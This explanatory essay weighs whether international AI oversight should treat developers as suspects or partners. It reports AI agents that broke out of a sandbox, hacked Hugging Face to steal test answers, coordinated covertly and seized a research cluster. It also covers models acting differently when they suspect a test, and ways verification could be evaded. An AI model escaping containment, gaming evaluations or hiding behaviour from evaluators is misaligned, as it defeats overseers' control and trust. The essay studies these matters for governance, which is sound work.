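# AI developers as suspects or as partners in international AI oversight

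## What international oversight of AI developers means

International oversight of AI developers means that outside bodies check, across borders, how developers build and test the most capable AI models. A developer here is any company or state laboratory that trains such models. An overseer is any outside body that checks a developer, whether an international agency, a national regulator or an evaluator with no legal powers. No international body has authority to inspect developers today. Governments and researchers are discussing whether to create one that does, and they disagree about whether it should treat developers as possible violators whose statements it must check or as partners who know more about the hazards than anyone else.

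An incident in July 2026 illustrates the choice. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in a server between their test environment and the internet and used it to get online. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

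If an international agency had existed that week with the power to send people to OpenAI, it could have sent inspectors to copy the logs and question staff separately about who knew what, and when. It could instead have sent engineers to work with OpenAI's engineers to find out how the models got out and whether other companies' models could do the same.

The incident called for both an inspector and an engineer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, says that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a server outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's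 network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The July post credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally but gave no date, which an inspector would ask for immediately and an engineer might never need. The August timeline puts the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

OpenAI picked its own reviewers. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, for an outside assessment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises and states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events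 between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the sightings in May and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself.

### Inspectors and engineers

The inspectors' approach is adversarial verification, which aims to catch deliberate cheating and does not rely on the inspected party to tell the truth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how states could police an AI treaty, defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The report assumes that cheaters have ample resources and work in secret, so its standard is that verification and enforcement should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making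 a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

The engineers' approach is a safety partnership, in which developers share information and staff time with an overseer to find and fix hazards, and nobody presumes wrongdoing. Its characteristic risk is regulatory capture, in which the overseer's decisions come to favor the companies it oversees over the public. This can happen without bribery, because an overseer that depends on a company for access, explanations and future invitations has reasons to accept the company's account of what is worth examining. Verification carries a different risk, since a company that expects punishment has reasons to write less down and to communicate through its lawyers. Responsive regulation is a middle course that starts cooperatively and becomes stricter with companies that break rules or conceal information.

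### Who can compel whom

METR had no right to enter OpenAI's offices. An outside evaluator has only the access a developer allows, for as long as the developer agrees, unless a law requires the developer to grant access. This is true even of an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its staff, systems or records.

The state whose law governs a developer, its home state, has the strongest powers over it. Two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, which Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes to the US government rather than to any technical or business reason. A home state can also shield its developers or come to depend on them. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that other countries will trust a verifier less if it hosts leading AI companies, because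 it could be lenient with them or use an inspection to spy on a rival's methods.

Oversight requires more than the power to switch a model off, and the American response to the July incident was patchy. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack. LawAI considered the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois together and thought it "far from clear" whether they required a report. Alabama's attorney general turned to consumer protection law instead. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reports that he is investigating whether the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke that law. The phrase covers both ignorant and culpable developers, and although a consumer lawsuit may not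 need to distinguish between them, an overseer deciding whom to send does.

A government can also bind foreign companies that want to sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission investigate and fine them. OpenAI has filed one such report, about a separate episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a messaging channel. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the timing is the key issue, since the episode dates from the spring.

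An international agency would hold only the powers that states granted it. It could not enter a building in California or Beijing unless the American or Chinese government had agreed to let it in. It would therefore have to deal with a company's government first, whether it treated the company as a suspect or as a partner.

### Misuse and loss of control

Much of the disagreement about whether to treat AI developers as suspects or as partners comes from disagreement about which danger is greatest. Some people worry most about misuse, in which people or states deliberately use AI to cause harm. Others worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and operators.

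If the danger is misuse by states, the developer may be the wrongdoer or work for a government that is. Neither a state that wants an AI system for attacking another country's power grid nor a company under its orders will declare the system. Asking such a developer to share its safety concerns would achieve little. The overseer needs evidence that the developer cannot easily fake, such as records of chips and electricity.

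In a loss of control, the developer may not know about the danger and may be among the first it hurts. OpenAI's models gained nothing from their attack. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the correct answers, but had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had reached those answers. To explain the attack, its staff went back through the models' written reasoning and other records that only the company held. They found that complicated cheating had become more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced it. They also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An inspector with a list of forbidden acts would probably not have thought to look in these records, and would have needed OpenAI's staff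 to make sense of them.

So a focus on misuse favours inspectors and a focus on loss of control favours engineers, but both have exceptions. The developer is not always to blame for misuse. Thieves can copy a model, and users can strip the safeguards from one that anyone can download, a risk that developers acknowledge in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a statement by governments and AI companies. In those cases the developer may be the overseer's best source of help. When the concern is loss of control, a company that discovers an alarming tendency in its next model may still keep quiet to protect the launch.

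Careless developers are the hardest to classify as suspects or partners, because they are both culprits and victims. OpenAI chose to run the models with reduced safeguards, missed what one of its own teams had seen, and restarted the tests before it understood the breach, but it also lost control of its own cluster. An overseer cannot treat a developer's disclosure of such failures as proof of good faith, though it would be foolish to discourage disclosure. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the announcement suited a company preparing to sell shares, since investors read a story about dangerous models as a story about powerful ones.

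### What exists in late 2026

The closest thing to a standing international overseer is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it and, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from Britain's AI Security Institute, turned its work toward the science of evaluation.

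The network's work is useful but modest. It finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full capabilities, and keep logs. The members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, but at the start of 2026 they had not agreed on how much evaluators should share. The network has no inspection role, and its members are open about pursuing national interests. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says the institute will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

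Several of the national institutes test models, generally because a developer has agreed to it. Australia's is typical of the newer ones. The Lowy Institute describes it as an advisory body with no AI-specific regulation behind it and no explicit mandate for verification. The Australian institute's access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rests on a memorandum of understanding that commits the company to joint safety evaluations.

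In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted at the time, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories therefore included few of the governments with the most developers to inspect.

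Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration names both misuse and loss of control and lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but its commitments are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with existing arrangements, and oversight stays with national authorities. The signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. The text published by Government.nl creates no inspectorate and sets no penalties.

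A different group of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China says the body will promote international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Neither aim gives the body the power to inspect AI developers.

### Treaties on paper

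International inspection of AI developers exists only in proposals so far. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those published since 2023. Most are based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so an outsider has some chance of counting them. The proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, but that threshold varies widely. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times higher. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵.

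Some proposals add further steps. One would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any such threshold quickly becomes outdated because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Two researchers in the survey argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

Overseers can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to judge whether those models are safe. Proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof for that judgement. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" before they proceed. Another researcher, Luca Righetti, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and looks for tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological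 weapon with a model's help. A developer that has not proved its model safe would be treated as unsafe under the first approach but given the benefit of the doubt under the second. Both approaches rely on tests that are not yet good enough for this purpose, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Nine months later, the existing network of these institutes dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to measurement.

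The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The proposed agreement would halt progress toward such systems by limiting AI training and tracking AI chips. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust one another. The institute concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

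### Evidence from elsewhere

No agency has ever inspected an AI developer under a treaty, so evidence on whether to treat developers as suspects or as partners has to come from neighbouring cases. Arms control has involved inspectors with real powers and states with reason to cheat. But nuclear tests leave physical traces that inspectors can look for. Australia alone hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban, including stations that listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. An AI model is a file, and copying it produces no comparable physical signal. Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have long experience with self-reporting, in which a company discloses its own violation, incident or hazard before the overseer finds it. But engineers in those industries usually understand why a machine failed, while AI developers often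 don't know why a model failed.

The remaining evidence comes from the AI field itself, in national laws and in voluntary arrangements such as METR's six days at OpenAI. It is the most directly relevant evidence and the easiest to misread. Many of the laws are new, and the voluntary arrangements involve developers that agreed to give outsiders access, often on terms they helped set. A developer with something serious to hide would have had little reason to agree.

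## The case for treating developers as possible violators

Advocates of adversarial verification worry about developers that would never have invited METR in. They argue that even if most developers would not cheat, an overseer cannot tell in advance which ones will, and that trusting a cheater could do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

A state could gain a great deal by cheating on an agreement about AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the benefits of a more capable AI system go mainly to its developer, while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone. A state that thinks the risks are small may therefore break an agreement that it would like everyone else to keep. The report plans for states that spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating verification. It also warns against predicting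 what such a state could do from what companies do now. Without an agreement, developers would probably do their largest training runs in a few big data centres, but a state with a run to hide could spread it over many small ones and accept the extra cost.

Companies have a milder version of the same motive. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to neglect risks to other people. They cite press reports that leading AI companies had fallen short of promises to invest in safety, rushed out products and suppressed whistleblowers.

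A developer also knows things that nobody can check from outside. An overseer that tests only the products on a company's website learns nothing about the models the company uses internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the overseer's questions and rig the answers. Such tests also don't show whether a model behaves dangerously because its safeguards never worked or because somebody removed them. Outsiders know the date of OpenAI's internal alert in July only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

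Many of the methods in the *Mechanisms* report require the monitored party to take part, for instance by listing its chips, but do not rely on that party being honest.

Some harms from AI cannot be undone. A regulator can make a bank repay its customers, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or revive people killed by a weapon the model helped design. If an overseer waits for proof of harm before it starts checking developers, it may start only after the catastrophe it was set up to prevent.

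### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, once relied heavily on what states told it. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that had gone "virtually undetected" during those inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* says that some of the work went on at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were checking.

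The IAEA concluded from its experience in Iraq, and soon afterwards in North Korea, that its safeguards had worked well on declared material but were poorly equipped to find anything else. Inspectors could confirm that all the declared material at a site was accounted for and still miss a nuclear weapons programme elsewhere on the same site.

Fixing this took most of the 1990s. The agency could take some of the new measures under its existing agreements, but others needed fresh legal authority from states. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year reappraisal that ended in 1997 with a template for a second agreement that states can sign in addition to their original one. A state with an Additional Protocol in force reports more about its nuclear activities and opens more places to inspectors. Inspectors had previously checked mainly whether any declared material was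 missing. With both agreements in force, according to the IAEA, they can also draw conclusions about whether a state has undeclared material or activities.

By March 2023 the protocol was in force in 141 states and in Euratom, the European nuclear community. But it remains voluntary, and the most powerful states signed on easier terms. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a fact sheet from an American nuclear-security organisation, explains that the United States kept a national security exemption and the right to decide when and where to restrict inspectors' access. The American protocol's stated purpose is to help the IAEA develop better tools for use in countries without nuclear weapons. Britain and France have no such exemption, but their protocols also aim to help detect secret work in other countries. The same arrangement would seriously weaken an AI agreement, because the states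 best placed to demand an exemption host the developers that most need checking.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to AI. Developers and cloud companies would confidentially declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they do with them. The overseer would then have four things to establish:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
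- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- The declared clusters are not doing undeclared work as well.
- No hidden clusters exist.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If three of them each had a 90% chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 20% chance, the overseer's chance of catching a careful violator would be about 20%. Before 1991, the IAEA was weakest at finding undeclared activity, so better accounting at declared sites would not have helped much.

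The scheme covers work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so it would mostly miss someone who misuses a stolen model on a handful of machines. For work of that size, Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle support all four checks, and an overseer would use several at once in case one failed.

Security features built into the chips would give the clearest view. One feature, secure boot, lets a chip run only approved system software, which can sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. Another, Confidential Computing, lets an overseer test a model without being able to copy it and without the developer seeing the test. Together, they could expose a developer that lied about how it trained a model or secretly ran extra work on declared chips. Manufacturers could go further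 and build chips that block forbidden work, which would make a hidden cluster useless for cheating.

A developer suspected of violations would have physical possession of the chips, and hardware security has a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that carried a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

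An overseer could instead attach its own network taps, which record a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Training a model on many chips produces heavy traffic between them, so taps could catch a developer that trained a model on a cluster it had declared was answering customers' questions. They could also catch large undeclared jobs on known clusters. But a tap that captured all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts, some of which they package together with the chips. Taps placed further away capture less, and they are useless if the developer encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

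Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. An overseer can use these measurements to estimate how much work a cluster did and compare the total with what the developer declared. The overseer can also rerun random segments of a declared training run on chips it trusts and check whether the results roughly match. A developer running a secret job would have to explain why its declared work took so long or used so much electricity. But the estimates are rough, and a small violation could fit inside the margin of error. That margin becomes more dangerous as better algorithms do more with the same computation. Developers might also construct fake results that pass the rerun test, and researchers do not yet have a complete solution to that problem.

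Taps and sensors cannot monitor a cluster that the overseer doesn't know about. To find hidden clusters, the overseer would track AI chips from factory to destruction. The *Mechanisms* report favours this over searching for secret data centres, because a building full of AI chips is hard to tell from other computing facilities and a developer can divide its work among several buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of where they went. Baker and colleagues would also let inspectors compare a data centre with its plans during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms.

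The other layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and meet the overseer regularly in person, so that a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer. Many people could notice a lie. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Inspectors would also interview staff and compare their answers, because a large group that has agreed on a false story may struggle to keep it straight. Both methods work against a large conspiracy but may fail if a few carefully chosen people do the forbidden work and everyone else knows nothing about it. AI adds to this weakness, because a developer needs fewer engineers when its models can do their work.

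National intelligence agencies could also look for violations, and they are the only source that does not need the suspect's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. But a third country may be unable to tell whether an accusation is based on evidence or politics, and a state with weak intelligence services would have to rely on the claims of states with stronger ones.

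Human sources and technical devices can support each other. A state that wanted to defeat the chips' security features would need engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and any of them could reveal the plan. Neither kind of evidence is yet enough to verify a treaty alone. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but their results are uncertain. Baker and colleagues think that a cheating state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could not verify rules for computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast allows for rapid progress in algorithms and for training runs split among many small sites.

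An agreement that could not wait five years would need more intrusive methods. The *Mechanisms* report says physical access can often make up for missing technology, for instance by having inspectors count chips by hand and install cameras. Such access adds to the risk of spying, which governments already fear. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices and that the developer control how much information leaves the building.

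### How often to inspect

Inspectors cannot check everything, so a state or company considering cheating will weigh its chances of being caught. Game theorists began to model this decision in the 1960s, in arms control studies that the American government commissioned.

In a simple model, a developer gains g by breaking a rule. The overseer inspects with probability p, and an inspection always detects a violation, for which the developer incurs a penalty F. The expected gain from breaking the rule is g − pF. Complying gains the developer nothing, so it has no reason to cheat as long as pF is at least g. If g is 10 and F is 100, one inspection for every ten opportunities to cheat is enough.

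Now suppose the gain from a violation, g, is 150 and the penalty, F, is still 100. Even if the overseer inspects every time, the violator comes out 50 ahead, so more inspectors will not deter it. The overseer could try to raise the penalty, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and a state that expects a decisive military advantage may not care about fines or sanctions. The overseer then has to make the violation impossible or stop it before the violator benefits, for instance with chips that will not run a forbidden job.

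That result depends on the violator keeping its gain after being caught. In the arms control model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state that is caught suffers the penalty and gains nothing. The state then complies if the chance of detection is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With the same figures, that threshold is 150/250, so a chance of detection just above 60% would deter a violator that no inspection rate could deter under the earlier assumption.

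For AI, the choice between the two approaches depends mainly on when inspectors detect a violation. An inspector who discovers an illegal training run halfway through can have it shut down, and the developer loses the money it spent. Once the developer has copied the finished model to a secret location, an inspector can only punish the developer. An early warning that is sometimes wrong may therefore be more useful than conclusive proof a year later.

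So far the overseer has inspected as often as the calculations required. But inspections cost money, so an overseer is tempted to skip them when it expects to find nothing. Suppose an inspection costs c and averts a loss of L when it finds a violation. If developers cheat at a rate q, the average inspection averts a loss of qL, so inspecting is worthwhile only when qL is more than c.

If developers never cheated, the overseer would stop inspecting and cheating would become attractive again, but if they always cheated, it would inspect constantly and they would stop. The two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone, when the cheating rate q equals c/L, where c is the cost of inspection and L is the loss averted. With an inspection cost of 1 and an averted loss of 50, developers cheat 2% of the time. Harsher penalties leave that rate unchanged and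 only let the overseer inspect less often.

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to Munich's public transport, where the authority keeps the fines and the predicted rate of fare-dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine. At that rate, fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered about half. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. An overseer of AI developers would need to make its inspections harder to detect, since developers are richer and better organised than fare-dodgers.

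The overseer can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In the first example, the gain was 10, the penalty 100, the inspection cost 1 and the averted loss 50. Without a commitment, the overseer inspects 10% of the time and developers still cheat 2% of the time. Its average cost is 1, made up of 0.1 for inspections and 0.9 for violations it misses. If it commits to inspecting 10% of the time, or slightly more, developers comply and its average cost falls to about 0.1.

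The number of visits is practically the same in both cases, but developers no longer have to cheat occasionally to give the overseer a reason to inspect. The overseer will come even when it expects to find nothing, and developers know it. But this promise has to be believable. A treaty that fixed the inspection rate and guaranteed the budget would be more convincing than a statement from an agency whose funding a government could cut after a few years without detected violations.

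The overseer should publish how often it inspects but keep the dates secret. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) shows how to spread a few inspections over a longer period when the inspected party can count the visits. Suppose an overseer can make only one inspection in four months, and the penalty equals what the violation would have earned. The overseer should inspect in the first month with probability one in five. As long as it has not yet inspected, the probability rises to one in four in the second month and one in three in the third, and in the fourth month it can inspect for certain.

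The schedule does not depend on how many violations the developer has already got away with, so the overseer can follow it without knowing that number. If the overseer can commit to its schedule, the developer complies as long as inspections remain, but is free to violate the rules after the last one. A treaty that allowed a fixed number of visits a year would have this weakness, because a developer could wait to commit violations until the year's visits had run out.

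Officials and political scientists have long objected that such models assume a state might cheat after it has ratified an agreement. Avenhaus replies that showing that a system of checks makes honesty the best policy requires working out what would happen to a cheater. On this view, treating a developer as a possible violator is a way to design the checks, not an accusation. *Inspector Leadership* observes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases and argues that this should influence how inspectors act. The simple models leave out penalties that depend on past conduct and the possibility that the threat of punishment will make developers hide more.

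### Evidence from workplaces

Treaty inspections rarely allow a clean test of whether inspecting works, because nobody can observe how the same state would have behaved without inspection. California's workplace safety regulator came closer to such a test from 1996 to 2006, when it randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

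Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

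Levine and his co-authors measured injuries with workers' compensation claims, rather than the logs employers keep for the regulator, because inspections do not change the incentive to record claims. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An overseer that relied on AI developers' incident reports would have the same difficulty. A rise in reported incidents after the first inspections might mean only that developers had started recording them.

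Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard", but a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate. The regulator had picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it picked from, so they built a comparison group by matching. The review still found that the two groups were very similar before the inspections.

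A later study of a federal programme used a true lottery and a larger sample, but its main result was weaker. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by an average of 3% over the inspection year and the next three, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The 4% may be too low, since inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report that randomly allocated federal inspections had a larger effect, each preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.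 They calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, found that selecting workplaces for inspection by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that were obeying every rule. It also missed firms that under-reported their injuries or whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. An AI developer with a clean record could likewise be under-reporting incidents or have hazards that have not yet caused serious harm, which is a reason to keep some inspections random.

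These studies support the claim that inspections can reduce harm without ruining the firms inspected. They provide less evidence about deterrence, because they measured what happened after a visit, not how the prospect of a visit affected other firms. Visits may also have helped in ways that had little to do with fear. Levine mentions that inspectors gave employers information and made them more aware of hazards, as an engineer sent by a safety partnership would.

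### Compliance and safety

A developer could pass every check in this section and still build something dangerous. An inspector who compared OpenAI's chips with its declared work in July would probably have found the company running the tests it had declared. Baker and colleagues concede that even if an overseer could prove that a developer had obeyed a technical rule, somebody would still have to show that the rule was relevant to the danger.

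Levine found that workplace injuries fell when inspectors enforced safety rules. Enforcing useless rules would have raised costs without preventing injuries, so on average the rules that inspectors made employers follow must have done some good. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss inspections as box-ticking, because the study counted injuries, not violations.

Evidence from workplace safety regulation is hard to apply to AI. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% change among a few hundred firms, so a regulator can find out that its rules don't work and rewrite them. Researchers can't do the same study on catastrophes that have never happened. An overseer that enforced the wrong rule on AI developers might not learn of the mistake until a disaster occurred.

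A better reply from advocates of verification is that good safety tests need it too. Even with an excellent test, an overseer has to know that the model it is testing is the one the developer will use. A dishonest developer could submit a less dangerous model for testing and release another. Most of the mechanisms that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to establish which models, data and code a developer used, regardless of which tests follow. The overseer could therefore replace a poor test with a better one and keep these mechanisms.

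Until the better tests exist, though, inspectors will tend to enforce what they can measure. Under the *Mechanisms* report's ideal, states would allow dangerous AI development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The report focuses instead on limiting training computation, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how to check such an argument. Inspectors can enforce a ban on hidden chips or oversized training runs even against a developer that lies to them, but they are much less equipped to find a flaw that an honest developer has missed in its own model.

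## The case for treating developers as partners

Advocates of a safety partnership argue first that even honest developers miss flaws. Nobody yet knows all the ways advanced AI can go wrong, so no overseer can list them in a rulebook and check developers against it. Somebody has to discover the hazards first, and the developers' own staff are best placed to do it.

A company can improve on everything its overseers measure while it heads for a disaster. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's final report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes such a case. BP announced in 2009 that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 in 2010. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP's managers had rewarded personal safety,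 such as avoiding slips and sprains, and neglected the hazards that could destroy a plant. Inspections like California's reduce injuries, but BP was already reducing injuries before the blowout.

Researchers who surveyed the rig owner's crews a few weeks before the blowout concluded that the crews "don't always know what they don't know". AI developers are in much the same position with their own models, and outsiders know even less. Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of security incidents. An agency investigating these incidents itself would need the companies' logs and people able to interpret them. The oil spill commission thought regulators would never match the oil industry's expertise, partly because they could not match its pay.

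Developers may also share a hazard without knowing it. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that both companies' agents had been working in supposedly secure internal environments. Whichever company understood the problem first could have warned the other. It would also have had a selfish reason to do so, since a disaster at one developer could turn governments and the public against all of them.

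### Why evaluators want to see inside the model

An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that such access is no longer enough to judge the risk of loss of control. The reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

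Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how suspecting a test affected its behavior. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% rate would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

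Evaluators can't rely on the written reasoning either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have:

- the model's raw written reasoning;
- the ability to train the model further;
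- versions of the model with reduced safeguards;
- its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer;
- any tool that the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness during its own tests.

Outside evaluators would get the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer showed that the outsiders didn't need it or could do equally good work another way. Apollo does not ask for training records, but outside evaluators should probably get those too, since OpenAI's staff needed them to explain the July attack.

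Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but its measurements do show that black-box results can mislead. They don't show that access depends on a developer's cooperation, since a law could compel the developer to hand over activations. It is harder to compel a developer to help interpret them. Anthropic developed the methods for suppressing evaluation awareness, and an evaluator who wanted to use them on a new model would need help from people who understood that model.

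### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The best-known safety partnership began after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to obeying the regulator's. Two months later, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

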